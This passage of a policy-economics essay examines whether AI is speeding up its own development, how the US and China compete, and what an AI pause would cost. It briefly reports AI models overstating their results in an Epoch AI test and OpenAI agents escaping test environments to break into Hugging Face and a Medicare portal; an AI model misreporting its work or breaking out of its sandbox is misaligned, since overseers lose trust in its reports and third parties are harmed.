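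The loop speeds up only if the help from AI grows faster than the difficulty of the research. Suppose one generation of models takes 12 months to develop, each generation makes research 50% faster, and each further improvement takes 20% more work to find. The next generation then takes 12 × 1.2 ÷ 1.5 = 9.6 months, and the one after that takes 7.7. Five generations take about 40 months instead of 60. But if each improvement takes 60% more work, the next generation takes 12.8 months and progress slows down, even though AI is doing more of the research. Chipmakers have needed ever more researchers to keep up the same pace, so AI research may also get harder.

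Research laboratories have weak links too. If writing code takes 30% of a research project and AI makes it instant, the project still takes 70% as long as before. If researchers spend half their time waiting for experiments to run, speeding up everything else can at most double their speed. AI might get around this limit by choosing better experiments, or by finding ways to run them with less computing power. Sarma and colleagues describe forecasters who expect such bottlenecks to keep progress gradual for a decade or more after AI can do all the research.

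They also point out that AI could progress rapidly inside laboratories while the world outside changes slowly. People who judged AI by productivity statistics or by how much their own offices had changed would then have little warning.

### Has the loop started?

Developers use their own models heavily. In February 2026 OpenAI said that GPT-5.3-Codex had been "instrumental in creating itself", as Sarma and colleagues report. By April, according to Tawil, top engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic claimed to have almost entirely automated their coding. Anthropic has also reported that it produces more code per person.

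These figures measure how much code AI writes, not how much it speeds up research. Developers' own impressions are also unreliable. In a 2025 METR trial that Sarma and colleagues describe, experienced programmers were 19% slower when they used AI, yet they thought it had made them 20% faster. The tools have improved a lot since then, but people may be no better at judging their own speed.

Amodei wrote in September that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. As Anthropic's chief executive, he can see internal results that outsiders can't. But the claim also supports Anthropic's case to investors and its case for pacing, so measurements from someone with less at stake would be better evidence.

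Google DeepMind reported nearly the opposite, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026). It had found no significant speed-up in its AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, and the company's internal index of AI capability had risen at a steady rate. Its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more computing power and organizational investment.

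In an interview published on November 29, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, November 2026). The situation may have changed within weeks, or Kavukcuoglu may have been speaking more loosely than the October report. Both statements could also be true. Sarma and colleagues note that a laboratory might need more and more automation just to maintain its pace. AI would then be responsible for much of the progress without speeding it up.

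Epoch AI ran a more direct test, described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026). It asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they hadn't seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated their results. Two newer models did better, though neither fully solved the task. They had already been exposed to the human method, so their results are weak evidence that they could have invented it.

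*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., July 2026) found a similar weakness. Agents did all the engineering for two unpublished research questions, but the researchers who had originally worked on those questions rejected both results. So AI can do much of the work of AI research, though in these tests it was poor at inventing and judging, which would be the weak links. However, inventing a whole method is a demanding test, and thousands of smaller improvements that people choose and check could speed up a laboratory considerably.

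The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, nevertheless moved its dates much earlier in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026). The update's forecasters all now think that AI that can replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. Previously, even the forecaster who expected it soonest gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory, so the forecast depends heavily on whether that estimate is right and whether the effect will compound.

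It seems very likely that AI now does a large share of the work at frontier developers. How much this speeds up their progress is still uncertain and may differ between companies. What developers believe about the speedup matters as much to the race as its actual size, and Anthropic, at least, has told investors that it will lose to its rivals without using AI to help build better AI.

### A race that customers only pay for

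A developer that expects the loop to continue has a strong reason to start early. In the example where generations get shorter, a three-month lead is at first a quarter of a generation. The seventh generation takes about three months, so by then the same lead is almost a whole generation, unless the follower copies the leader's methods. This is true whether customers take two years or twenty to reorganize. A developer might even prefer to keep its best model for its own research and sell a weaker one.

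But it can't ignore customers altogether, because they help pay for the computers. Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing for research and development in the first half of 2026, equal to about 60% of its revenue. If customers had bought much less, Anthropic would have had to raise more from investors or do less research.

How long a developer can manage without more revenue depends on how soon it expects the loop to pay off. Anthropic's share offering raised $81.3 billion. That would pay for a little over two years of research computing, ignoring all other costs, if spending started at the first-half rate of $19.4 billion a year and doubled each year. Two years would be long enough if the AI Futures Project is right about 2027. If the loop took ten years, customers would have to pay for most of it, and Anthropic would have good reason to care how quickly they reorganize.

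## Do governments compete to build the most capable AI or to use AI most widely?

The United States and China are doing both, with different emphases. China's published plans are mainly about getting AI into factories, schools and public services, and mention general AI only briefly. American policy also promotes use, but in Washington the contest is often discussed as a race to general AI. Slow absorption may reassure a government that mainly wants wider use, but not one that fears that a rival will build general AI.

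### Spreading a technology and inventing it

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that countries gain on their rivals by spreading a general-purpose technology through the whole economy, and that inventing it first or dominating the newest industry matters much less. *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025) discusses the book's evidence and its weaknesses, and Ding replies.

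The clearest comparison is between Germany and the United States in the late 19th century. Germany had outstanding chemists and led the new chemical industry, but the American economy pulled ahead because its manufacturers spread machine tools and interchangeable parts across many industries and applied basic chemical processes more widely. Ding makes a similar argument about the 1980s, when Japan led in consumer electronics but computers spread further through the American economy.

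Ding's explanation is that invention takes a few brilliant specialists, whereas diffusion takes many competent engineers. Countries succeed when their schools and training systems produce those engineers. Mechanics' institutes helped do this through evening lectures during Britain's industrial revolution, as universities did through computer science degrees in the computer age. A company like MedTech needs people who can work out what its salespeople should do with an AI model, rather than people who can invent a new kind of model.

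Daniel Drezner, one of the reviewers, objects that the theory works only in hindsight, because nobody can be sure early on which technologies will be general-purpose. Even if leaders could tell, the benefits would arrive decades later, after they had left office. Ding answers that patents give some early signs, and that leaders can at least avoid harmful policies such as turning away Chinese students who would add to America's supply of AI engineers. But he concedes that the benefits of wide use go to many scattered groups, while policies for a leading industry benefit a few. Governments might therefore support frontier developers even where training engineers would do more for the country.

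Another objection is more specific to AI. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen ask whether AI is unique because it replaces workers and could drive its own diffusion. If so, AI could do the work of the engineers Ding says a country must train, and the country with the best AI might also use it most.

In ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, Ding accepts that AI could differ from earlier technologies, especially if it speeds up its own development. But he points to an OpenAI experiment in which three engineers built a software product without writing any code by hand. For a time they spent every Friday cleaning up poor AI output, and they had to redefine their jobs around directing and checking agents. Ding expects an entire economy or army to take far longer to adapt. However, the experiment suggests that a small, skilled team can adapt fairly quickly, and a government might need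 only a few such teams for some purposes.

### The case for paying less attention to general AI

Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Selina Xu brought a similar argument to a wider audience in an August 2025 New York Times article, *Silicon Valley Needs to Stop Obsessing Over Superhuman A.I.* They worried that American companies were so fixated on general AI that they were alienating the public and neglecting what existing models could do. Meanwhile, Chinese companies were putting AI into hospitals, electric cars, home appliances and the messaging app WeChat, and Chinese villages were holding competitions to improve AI tools for the harvest. Schmidt and Xu thought that careful use of existing models could already deliver many of the benefits people expected from general AI in science, education and health care.

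Schmidt and Xu also doubted that general AI was close. More than three quarters of the 475 respondents to a survey by an academic AI society thought present approaches were unlikely to produce it. That part of the argument looks weaker after the advances of 2026, but the part about neglected uses doesn't depend on it. Schmidt and Xu wanted uses to advance along with the frontier, and didn't ask anyone to stop improving models.

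Schmidt and Xu agree with Ding that widespread use of AI matters, but they fear that China is ahead. Ding thinks the United States is better placed because more of the necessary skills are spread through its economy, and notes that Chinese businesses have adopted cloud computing at half the American rate. Schmidt and Xu point to popular apps and harvest competitions rather than business software, so both sides could be right about what they describe. American officials have a more urgent reason to promote AI use if they believe Schmidt and Xu than if they believe Ding.

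### China's plans

The main official text on AI use is *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative*, which China's central government, the State Council, issued in August 2025. It covers six fields: science, industry, consumption, people's livelihoods, government and international cooperation. The government wants the "penetration rate" of new smart devices and AI agents to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. By 2035, it wants China to have fully become an "intelligent economy" and "smart society".

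Much of the policy concerns co-invention. The State Council encourages companies to build AI into their organizational structures and business processes. It also promises more AI education and skills training, shared sites for trying out applications, and rules that tolerate failed experiments.

But the numerical targets measure absorption poorly. Buying a phone with an AI assistant might bring the country closer to 70% without changing how anybody works. Victor Seow, a historian who also reviewed Ding's book, asks who decides what counts as successful uptake and warns that governments' technical systems are prone to overstatement. A quota for AI queries at MedTech mostly just increased the number of queries. Local officials under pressure to meet a national target could easily get a similar result.

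The same text supports research on basic models, AI chips and very large computing clusters, so it doesn't suggest that China would delay building more capable AI until users caught up. Wider use could even increase China's interest in better models, because customers who have reorganized around a technology gain more from each improvement, as Bresnahan and Trajtenberg showed for businesses.

China's Five-Year Plan for 2026–2030 continues the emphasis on using AI. GMF's *China’s Next Technology Push* says Beijing is treating AI as a general-purpose technology and prioritizing broad deployment over an exclusive focus on the frontier. But Xinhua's *China to advance smart economy, promote digital, intelligent development* (2026) reports that the plan also includes a call to "explore development paths of artificial general intelligence".

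The mention of general AI in China's 15th Five-Year Plan was the first in a major national policy document since a brief one at a 2023 meeting of Communist Party leaders, according to *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026). That analysis describes the wording as cautious and says it implies no deadline or preferred method. The Chinese term can also mean "general artificial intelligence", which doesn't necessarily mean a machine that matches people at everything. Caixin's *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026) likewise calls the plan's tone on AI "remarkably subdued", at a time when Chinese developers had built seven of the world's 28 highest-rated language models.

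### Do China's leaders want general AI?

The Wire China's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* (2025) calls the story of an escalating race to general AI powerful but misleading, since China is pursuing longer-term development goals. In a response to Schmidt, CSET, a Georgetown University center that studies technology and security, argues instead that China leads in spreading AI but has "by no means de-emphasized" its state-sponsored pursuit of general AI. China is following several routes to it, including AI modeled on the brain and "embodied" AI, which learns by acting in the physical world and which many leading Chinese scientists consider the most promising route. If they are right, a factory robot would be both a practical use of AI and a step toward general AI, and foreign observers would have trouble telling which purpose a program served.

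The think tank CNAS concludes in *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) that general AI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but is not the guiding aim that it is in Silicon Valley, and might never become one.

Spending is also hard to interpret. According to Brookings, Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together plan to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone. Per company and per year, the American figure is about nine times as large. The gap could mean that Chinese companies are less interested in the frontier, but it could also reflect the American export controls and limited capital that, Brookings says, restrict how much computing Chinese laboratories can get. Until China gets more chips, it may be hard to tell from its spending whether it is unable to race or doesn't want to.

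### American policy

A January 2025 executive order, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, made it American policy to sustain and enhance the country's dominance in AI. Dominance could mean having the best models or getting the most out of them. The AI Now Institute, a critic of the AI industry, cites the order in arguing that both the Biden and Trump administrations used investment, executive authority and a lack of regulation to push American companies ahead in a race to general AI.

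The White House has also tried to promote AI use. *America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025, describes slow adoption as a bottleneck, especially in large, established organizations, and recommends setting up places where companies can test AI tools under lighter rules. It also promotes exports of American AI, which would spread use abroad and bring in revenue for American developers.

Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, says Washington's strategy rests on the belief that whoever reaches general AI first wins a permanent advantage, so the United States should go as fast as possible and deny China chips. Although Graylin thinks this account is incomplete, it helps explain the official response when the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI called for slower development in September 2026. President Trump pushed back, and the White House did not want to lose its edge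 over China, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

Chip policy doesn't fit so well with the belief that the first country to reach general AI would win forever. In January 2026 the administration issued rules that would let Chinese customers buy some advanced American chips. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* says one of these, Nvidia's H200, has about 32% more processing power than Huawei's best chip and 50% more memory bandwidth. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had defended selling China Nvidia's "fourth-best" chip. Officials who were sure of a permanent win would probably not sell their rival better chips than it could make. The administration seems to want both to lead in AI and to sell chips to China, or at least it includes people who want each.

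Most other governments have no frontier developer to support, so they can compete only on how widely they use AI. Osborne reports that Estonia, Greece, Jordan and Kazakhstan are among the first partners in OpenAI's education program. Such governments have little direct influence over how fast the frontier moves, though their purchases help fund frontier development.

### If national power comes from use

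Suppose a country's benefit from AI equals the capability of its models multiplied by the share of their potential that its economy has absorbed. Two countries start with models at a capability of 100. Over three years, one races to 150 and absorbs 10% of its models' potential, for a benefit of 15. The other slows down and reaches 125 but absorbs 20%, for a benefit of 25. The country with the weaker models benefits more, as Ding's theory would predict.

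If the second country had also raced, its benefit would have been 30, so slowing down reduced its benefit by 5. If it had already been absorbing 80%, the same slowdown would have reduced its benefit by 20. A country with much left to absorb therefore loses less by slowing down, and in this example it could make up the whole loss by raising absorption from 20% to 24%. But the loss is one sixth of the benefit in both cases, so a leader who thinks in proportions might find the argument less persuasive.

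The example also assumes that AI adds nothing to national power until the economy absorbs it. That may be roughly true of industrial productivity, but it is much more doubtful for cyber operations, weapons and research.

### If a rival could skip the lag

In *2028: Two scenarios for global AI leadership*, published in May 2026, Anthropic argues that the United States should protect its advantage in computing power and that democracies should adopt AI faster. In a passage quoted by ChinAI, the company expects a government to deploy new military capabilities, such as finding software vulnerabilities or coordinating drone swarms, "in weeks, not years". Ding replies that electricity took decades to transform armed forces, mainly by improving communications, transport and logistics. He also says that people have exaggerated AI's role in drones.

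Ding's reply is more convincing about drones than about hacking. An army has to buy drones, train crews and keep them supplied. Breaking into a computer may take little more than a capable model and Internet access. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped their test environments, broke into the AI company Hugging Face and got into a non-public Medicare statistics portal in Australia. Nobody had to reorganize an economy or an intelligence agency first for this to happen.

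Defenders can use AI too, so these incidents don't show that hacking would give a country a lasting advantage. Ding cites Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, which used Anthropic's Mythos model. He calls the results a wake-up call, but says they also showed that many of Mozilla's systems were fairly well protected.

AI research could also advance without broad absorption. ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* says China appears to lead in spreading the use of AI, but the United States is ahead in AI that improves itself, where a lead could grow quickly. Chinese leaders who accepted this would have reason to worry about falling behind at the frontier even if AI Plus met all its targets.

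CNAS argues that general AI would not automatically bring dominance, because a government would still have to apply it to particular tasks at a reasonable cost, which might not always work. But it also recommends that the United States prepare to reverse-engineer or steal general AI if China gets it first, and rehearse when it might intervene to stop China from building it. Such plans can be justified even if the chance of a large loss is modest.

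In the earlier example, the second country lost 5 by slowing down. Suppose its leaders see a 5% chance that a rival with better models would skip the adoption lag and do damage of 1,000 on the same scale. The expected loss is 50, ten times the loss from slowing down. If they think racing would prevent that loss, they will race, and slow adoption by their own hospitals and insurers will hardly affect the decision.

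### Can the United States afford to slow down?

In an analysis published by the research organization Forethought in October 2026, Parrack assumes that pacing would make AI safer and asks whether it would weaken the United States against China. Under pacing, companies might face a limit on the computing power they use for research, but they would continue to deploy AI. Parrack concludes that the United States can accept pacing because its main advantage is having about nine times China's AI computing power, not the few months by which its models lead.

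Pacing might not slow American progress much. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a canceled release had already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months, and a steadier pace might avoid some of these setbacks. It would also give laboratories time to improve their security, which matters because an American lead could disappear quickly if China can steal a model or copy the methods behind it.

Computing power also speeds up research, but less than proportionally. Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the computing power of its Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast when their models are equally capable. This implies that speed rises roughly with the square root of computing power. The American laboratory could then match the Chinese laboratory's speed with about 29% of its own computing power. If it used 57%, twice the Chinese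 laboratory's total, its research would be about 1.4 times as fast, and it could use the other 43% for safety and security.

Computers not used for research could run AI workers. On a scale where China's computing power is 1, America's is 9. If China puts half its computing power into research and the United States matches that amount, the United States has 8.5 left for deployment and China has 0.5, a ratio of 17 to 1. If three American companies each matched China's research effort, the ratio would still be 15 to 1.

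Other estimates of the gap are smaller. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) put the American share of computing capacity at 77% and the Chinese share at 12%, or about 6.4 to 1. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* estimated that the United States had 14.3 million AI chips at the end of 2025 and China had 4.6 million, or about 3 to 1, but it notes that the gap in computing power is larger. To match Parrack's ninefold gap, the average American chip would have to be nearly three times as powerful as the average Chinese one.

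Parrack considers the possibility that China could pool its computing power while American companies could not. This would matter a great deal for research, because four equal Chinese laboratories working as one would have more computing power than an American laboratory 3.5 times the size of each. The United States would still have far more computing power in total, but it might need its companies to cooperate to benefit from it.

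Export controls could also fail. If imported or smuggled chips doubled China's computing power, the ratio of American to Chinese computing power would fall to 4.5:1, and the ratio for deployment would fall from 17:1 to 8:1. That would still be a large advantage, but American chip sales could reduce it further. Whether the United States could pace AI development and keep its advantage therefore depends partly on export controls, which the administration has been loosening.

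The most serious danger is that the United States might accidentally fall behind. Parrack's argument partly addresses this danger. If the two countries' models were equally good, the United States could still run nine times as many AI workers, enough to put several defenders against every Chinese attacker. But if China's models were clearly better, one of them might find an attack that nine weaker American ones would miss. Keeping American research at or above China's level should make a Chinese lead less likely, provided the United States can tell how much computing China uses for research.

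Slow absorption weakens the economic side of Parrack's argument. Nine times as many AI workers are worth nine times as much only if American companies have organized work for them, and Americans recently used generative AI in 6.3% of their working hours. Slow absorption weakens the military side less, because a cyber defense agency could put many agents to work without waiting for ordinary businesses. If companies couldn't find enough customers for the rest of the computers, they would be tempted to use them for research, and a government that wanted to control the pace of AI would have to stop them.

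## What would a pause cost, and would it let the economy catch up?

Even if the United States could slow down without losing ground to China, people everywhere would wait longer for whatever the next models can do. The harm from waiting would probably be greater than supporters of a pause often claim. They argue that it would be very small because the economy has barely begun to use current AI. But companies tend to start with the newest model instead of working through the older ones, so a two-year delay in the next model would put off most of its benefits by about two years. Slow absorption does make the delay less harmful, but mainly because the losses would come later. A pause might also persuade hesitant buyers to start reorganizing, though nobody has shown that it would.

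### A limit on how fast an economy can adapt

A detailed version of the argument that a pause would sacrifice little dates from 2023, the year of the "AI summer" open letter. The argument is that every economy has an adaptive limit, a maximum rate at which it can adjust to new technology. Wages and prices change slowly, a degree takes three to six years, and many people stay in a job for five to ten. Adjusting to GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, might therefore take five to ten years. OpenAI released GPT-4 within a few months. On this argument, it could have waited until between 2028 and 2033 and the economy would have gained just as much, because companies change their staff too slowly for a better chatbot to matter. Going faster would only add unemployment, fraud and larger dangers.

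The argument came with a proposal to cap growth in the computing used to train the largest models at 58% a year. Under that cap, GPT-4 would have arrived in March 2029, six years later than it did. Another part of the argument was that slow adjustment reduces the short-term profit from training a better model, which should make an agreement to slow down easier to reach. The same effect follows from Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's model when the next product is as hard to absorb as the present one.

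Critics replied that economies don't adapt to one model at a time. A company that took up AI in 2024 would start with GPT-4 rather than install GPT-2 and GPT-3 first, just as many poorer countries got mobile phones without first building landline networks to every house. GPT-4's effects might take years to unfold, but that period would overlap with the adjustment to GPT-3.5. Companies would also avoid wasting money on procedures designed for the weaker tool. Defenders of the limit answered that each new model still forces some people to change jobs, and that a society can fix only so many problems at once.

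GPT-4 now looks like a poor example for the argument. By 2026 Anthropic's customers were paying it billions of dollars a month for models far more capable than GPT-4, although most businesses had reorganized very little. Some of that money may have bought nothing useful, as with MedTech's junk queries. But it's hard to believe customers would have been as well off with GPT-3.5 until 2028.

### The cost of a two-year delay

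Suppose the next generation of AI could eventually raise output by 10%, and a pause delays it by two years. As in the earlier examples, users have absorbed a fraction 1 − e^(−kt) of the gain t years after release. If they can absorb the next generation while they are still absorbing the present one, the pause delays the whole path of benefits by two years. The total shortfall over all future years is 2 × 10%, or 20% of one year's output. This total is the same for any value of k, because slower absorption makes the yearly loss smaller at first but also makes it last longer.

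Discounting reduces the loss, and reduces it more when users are slow. With a discount rate of r, the loss is

0.10 × k / [r(r + k)] × (1 − e^(−2r))

The table uses a discount rate of 5% and gives losses as a percentage of one year's output.

| Absorption | Time to absorb half the gain | Loss during the two years of the pause | Total loss | Total loss, discounted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 0.5 | 1.4 years | 7.4% | 20% | 17.3% |
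| k = 0.05 | 14 years | 1.0% | 20% | 9.5% |

The third column helps explain why a pause can look almost free. With slow users, the economy loses only 1.0% of a year's output during the pause, but 95% of the undiscounted loss comes after the pause ends.

The result is very different if the economy has to finish absorbing present AI before it can start on the next generation. If that takes ten years, a two-year pause won't delay users' adoption of the next generation. If it takes one year, the pause will delay adoption by a year.

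Evidence on AI use mostly supports overlap. MedTech began with DeepSeek's models in 2025 and did not need to master an older chatbot first. Software companies on OpenRouter often switch to a new model within weeks. But some organizations do have a queue. A hospital has only so many people who can test a new tool, and factory owners with a working steam plant often kept it until it wore out. If a quarter of the next generation's gains had to wait in queues longer than the pause, the discounted loss would fall by a quarter, to 13% with quick users or 7% with slow ones.

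Researchers could test this more directly. *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a debate in Asterisk, includes a proposed test of whether the outside world limits the speed of AI development, a claim too broad for a yes-or-no forecast. Each side would name indicators in advance, and people would then judge whose view fits the data better. A good indicator for the adaptive limit would be how quickly late starters catch up. If companies that first used AI in 2026 take only months to use it as deeply as companies that started in 2023, they didn't need to absorb the older models first.

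### Time for people to adjust

The adaptive-limit argument is also about harm. *We Should Slow Down* (2026), a blog post supporting the *Pacing the Frontier* statement, warns that rapid change could strain an already fragile social fabric. It adds that competition and the need to repay debts may keep the leading companies from giving people time to adapt.

Slow absorption makes this fear less urgent for jobs. Suppose the next generation will eventually make 10% of workers change jobs, at the same rate as employers absorb it. In the first year, 3.9% of workers would have to move if k is 0.5, but only 0.5% if k is 0.05. Slow absorption lowers the economic cost of a pause, but it also gives people more time to find other work without one. It's therefore hard to argue both that companies are too slow to benefit from a new model and that it will soon put huge numbers of people out of work. The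 fear makes more sense for general AI that employers could use without reorganizing, or for fraud and hacking, which don't depend on employers adopting AI.

A pause also postpones disruption without spreading it out. If k is 0.5, 3.9% of workers will still have to move in the first year after the next generation arrives, unless governments or employers have used the extra time to prepare. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) similarly argues that halting AI and resuming later from a worse position would be a blunder, whereas pacing could make progress more gradual.

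### How much output is at stake?

The 10% in the example is invented, and real estimates vary widely. In November 2025 Anthropic estimated how much the models of that time could add to American productivity. It had Claude estimate how long the tasks in 100,000 of its conversations would take with and without AI, then weighted the savings by how much of the economy's work consists of such tasks. Claude estimated that AI typically cut the time a task took by about 80%. If everyone adopted the models over ten years, annual productivity growth would be 1.8 percentage points higher, which would make output per hour about 20% higher after a decade than it would otherwise be.

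The estimate supports the claim that current AI has a lot of unused value, but it is probably too high. It left out the time people spend checking results after the conversation ends, and people tend to bring Claude tasks it is good at. The executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues expected a gain of only 1.4% over three years.

In *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, a report for RAND, Sytsma (2025) asked what the economy would lose by never moving beyond AI that assists people. The report compares two imaginary economies from 2025 to 2045. In "Tool World", AI makes workers and researchers more productive but can't replace them. In "Agent World", AI can do their jobs, and the number of AI workers depends on how much computing power the economy has. Because nobody knows how productive these AI workers would be, Sytsma ran 1,000 simulations with different assumptions.

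Agent World's economy grew an average of 3.8 percentage points a year faster and was about 3.6 times as large by 2045. The median difference was 2.6 points, because explosive growth in some simulations pulled up the average. Agent World did slightly worse in about 2% of all simulations, usually because it had too little computing power or its agents were inefficient.

Sytsma presents these results as an upper bound. The model assumes that the agents are safe, that they can fully substitute for people, and that the economy adjusts without friction, so it has no absorption lag. If such a lag delayed every benefit by ten years, the benefits would be worth 45% as much at the report's discount rate of 8%.

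The two estimates differ on how much people would gain from existing AI during a pause. Sytsma's Tool World grows only 0.2 percentage points a year faster than an economy with no AI, and its output is 3% higher by 2045. Anthropic's annual figure for assistive models is nine times as high. If Sytsma's estimate is closer, an "AI summer" spent using existing tools would be rather disappointing, and most of the value would come from the systems that a pause delays.

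Sytsma also estimated that getting self-multiplying agents one year earlier was worth 60% of a year's output in the median simulation, with most results between 20% and 380%. Two years would be worth about 120%, or 7 to 13 times the discounted losses in the table above. The gap is so large mainly because Sytsma's delay holds back an economy whose growth is accelerating, while the table counts a single 10% improvement. A pause that also delayed every later generation would cost more than the table shows.

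Even a large loss of output might be worth accepting if a pause made a catastrophe less likely. If output stayed at its present level forever, all future output would be worth 20 years' output at a 5% discount rate. A pause costing 17.3% of a year's output would then be worthwhile if it cut the chance of losing everything by 0.9 percentage points. With slow users, 0.5 points would be enough. This calculation counts only output, and most people would value survival much more. Sytsma calculates that a very cautious planner would give up Agent World through 2045 for safety or other benefits worth 1.2 years' output, and comments that this could be a low bar if the alternative is human extinction.

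The cost also depends on how long a slowdown lasts. Parekh reports that Anthropic has delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. In the 10% example, a six-week delay would cost about 1% of a year's output. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks that making the risk very small would take "many years of slowdown". After discounting, a ten-year slowdown would cost 72% of a year's output with quick users and 39% with slow ones.

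### Delayed medicines

Patients can take a new drug without reorganizing anything, so the slow adoption of AI in offices and factories does little to reduce the harm from delaying medical research. Suppose a better model would lead researchers to a drug that saves 50,000 lives a year, and testing takes eight years. If the model arrives two years late, so does the drug, and 100,000 people die whom it would have saved. The length of the trials affects only when those deaths occur.

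This calculation would also change if hospitals already had more promising drugs than they could test. Another candidate would have to wait, so finding it two years later might make no difference. Researchers could also keep using existing models during a pause and might find the drug anyway, which would fit Schmidt and Xu's view of what those models can do. A pause could also exempt specialized drug-discovery programs, as Aguirre's proposal to develop narrow systems would. So the medical harm could be anywhere from very small to larger than all the economic losses, depending on how much research needs models that don't exist yet.

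### Would buyers stop waiting for something better?

A pause might lead people to adopt present AI faster, because rapid improvement can slow adoption. Nathan Rosenberg, a historian of technology, pointed out in 1976 that buyers who expect a better machine soon have good reason to put off buying the present one.

For example, suppose an insurance office could spend $10 million to reorganize around a model and save $6 million a year. It would recover its money in 20 months. But if the manager expects a new model in a year that will require a different reorganization, the office would save only $6 million before then, so it does better to wait. A two-year pause would raise the savings to $12 million, making the reorganization worthwhile if the office started at once. If the manager took a year to decide, only $6 million of savings would be left, less than the office would spend.

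In *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, Tewari (2026) adds a third option to this decision. A company can deploy AI fully now, wait for the next model, or run a pilot, which costs little and earns nothing immediately but teaches the company how to use AI. The company's gain in each period is its readiness to use AI multiplied by the quality of the model. If it deploys now, it captures only part of any later improvement unless it pays to rebuild its system.

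In one of Tewari's examples, the present model has a quality of 1, deployment costs 2, and the deployed system captures 20% of later improvement. If the company expects the next model to have a quality of 1.8, deploying now is worth −0.10, waiting 0.01 and a pilot 0.12. If it expects 2.4, deploying now is worth 0.02, waiting 0.16 and a pilot 0.73. Expecting faster progress raises the value of all three options, but it also gives the company more reason to delay committing to AI.

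A pause wouldn't necessarily make every company deploy. The table below applies Tewari's numbers to two companies, one readier to use AI than the other. It leaves out uncertainty about the next model and treats a pause as no improvement in the second period.

| Company | Best choice if the next model has a quality of 2.4 | Best choice if there is no better model |
|---|---|---|
| Less ready (0.8) | pilot, worth 0.72 | wait, worth 0 |
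| Readier (1.1) | pilot, worth 1.40 | deploy, worth 0.34 |

During a pause, the readier company stops experimenting and deploys, as supporters of a pause would hope, but it gains less than it would have from running a pilot and then deploying a better model. The less ready company gives up its pilot, because present AI isn't worth the cost of deployment and no better model will arrive soon enough to change that. A pause can speed up absorption at some companies and discourage others from learning about AI.

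Companies have less reason to wait when they can switch models easily. With an expected quality of 2.4, if the first company's system captured 80% of later improvement instead of 20%, deploying at once would be worth 0.81, more than the pilot. Software companies that change models by editing a line of code are probably in this position. Competition also weakens the incentive to wait, since a company that holds off may lose customers to one that doesn't.

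A little evidence suggests that companies do hold off. Tewari cites Gandhi and colleagues (2026), who found that companies whose workers were more exposed to generative AI cut their investment after a popular AI assistant launched in late 2022, and who attribute the cuts to uncertainty and the value of waiting. But companies that cut overall investment were not necessarily putting off AI, and interest rates were rising at the time, which could have hurt the exposed companies more than others. Tewari's own paper is purely theoretical, and he works for a firm that invests in AI.

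Rao (2026) wrote *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* for people who want technology to advance as fast as possible. Its motto, "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI", adapts a military saying about how hurrying causes mistakes. Applied to absorption, the motto implies that society might get more from AI sooner if the frontier moved at a pace users could follow.

The earlier example shows how much faster users would have to absorb present AI. Suppose present AI could also raise output by 10%, with all of that gain still to come. If k is 0.05, a two-year pause costs 9.5% of a year's output by delaying the next generation. The pause would make up for that loss if users absorbed present AI slightly more than twice as fast while it lasted, even if they then returned to their old pace. If k is already 0.5, the pause costs 17.3%, and absorbing present AI instantly would add only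 18.2%. So Rao's case is much stronger if users are very slow and uncertainty about the next model is a main reason.

That second condition is doubtful. The obstacles users and researchers describe most often are missing skills, unreliable output, regulation, and the difficulty of changing how people work. A pause would not directly remove any of them. A company would also keep waiting if it expected a much better model as soon as the pause ended.

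### Better models also remove obstacles

If companies are holding back because current models aren't good enough, a pause would leave them with the same problem for longer. Epoch AI's researchers would still have models that fall short of the standard they expect of employees. A pause would also delay improvements like the better Korean-language skills that probably helped raise AI use in South Korea. And if Patel is right that models need to learn on the job as a new employee does, the next generation might spare companies much of the reorganizing that a pause is supposed to give them time to do.

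Some of these obstacles can disappear without a new model. Thompson says AI agents became far more useful around the release of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, and he credits changes to its harness, Claude Code, more than the model itself. A pause only on training more capable models would let developers keep improving harnesses, and might push them to do more of it, since they could no longer win customers with a better model. But the improved harness still depended on a model good enough to use it, so these gains may not continue for long on the same model.

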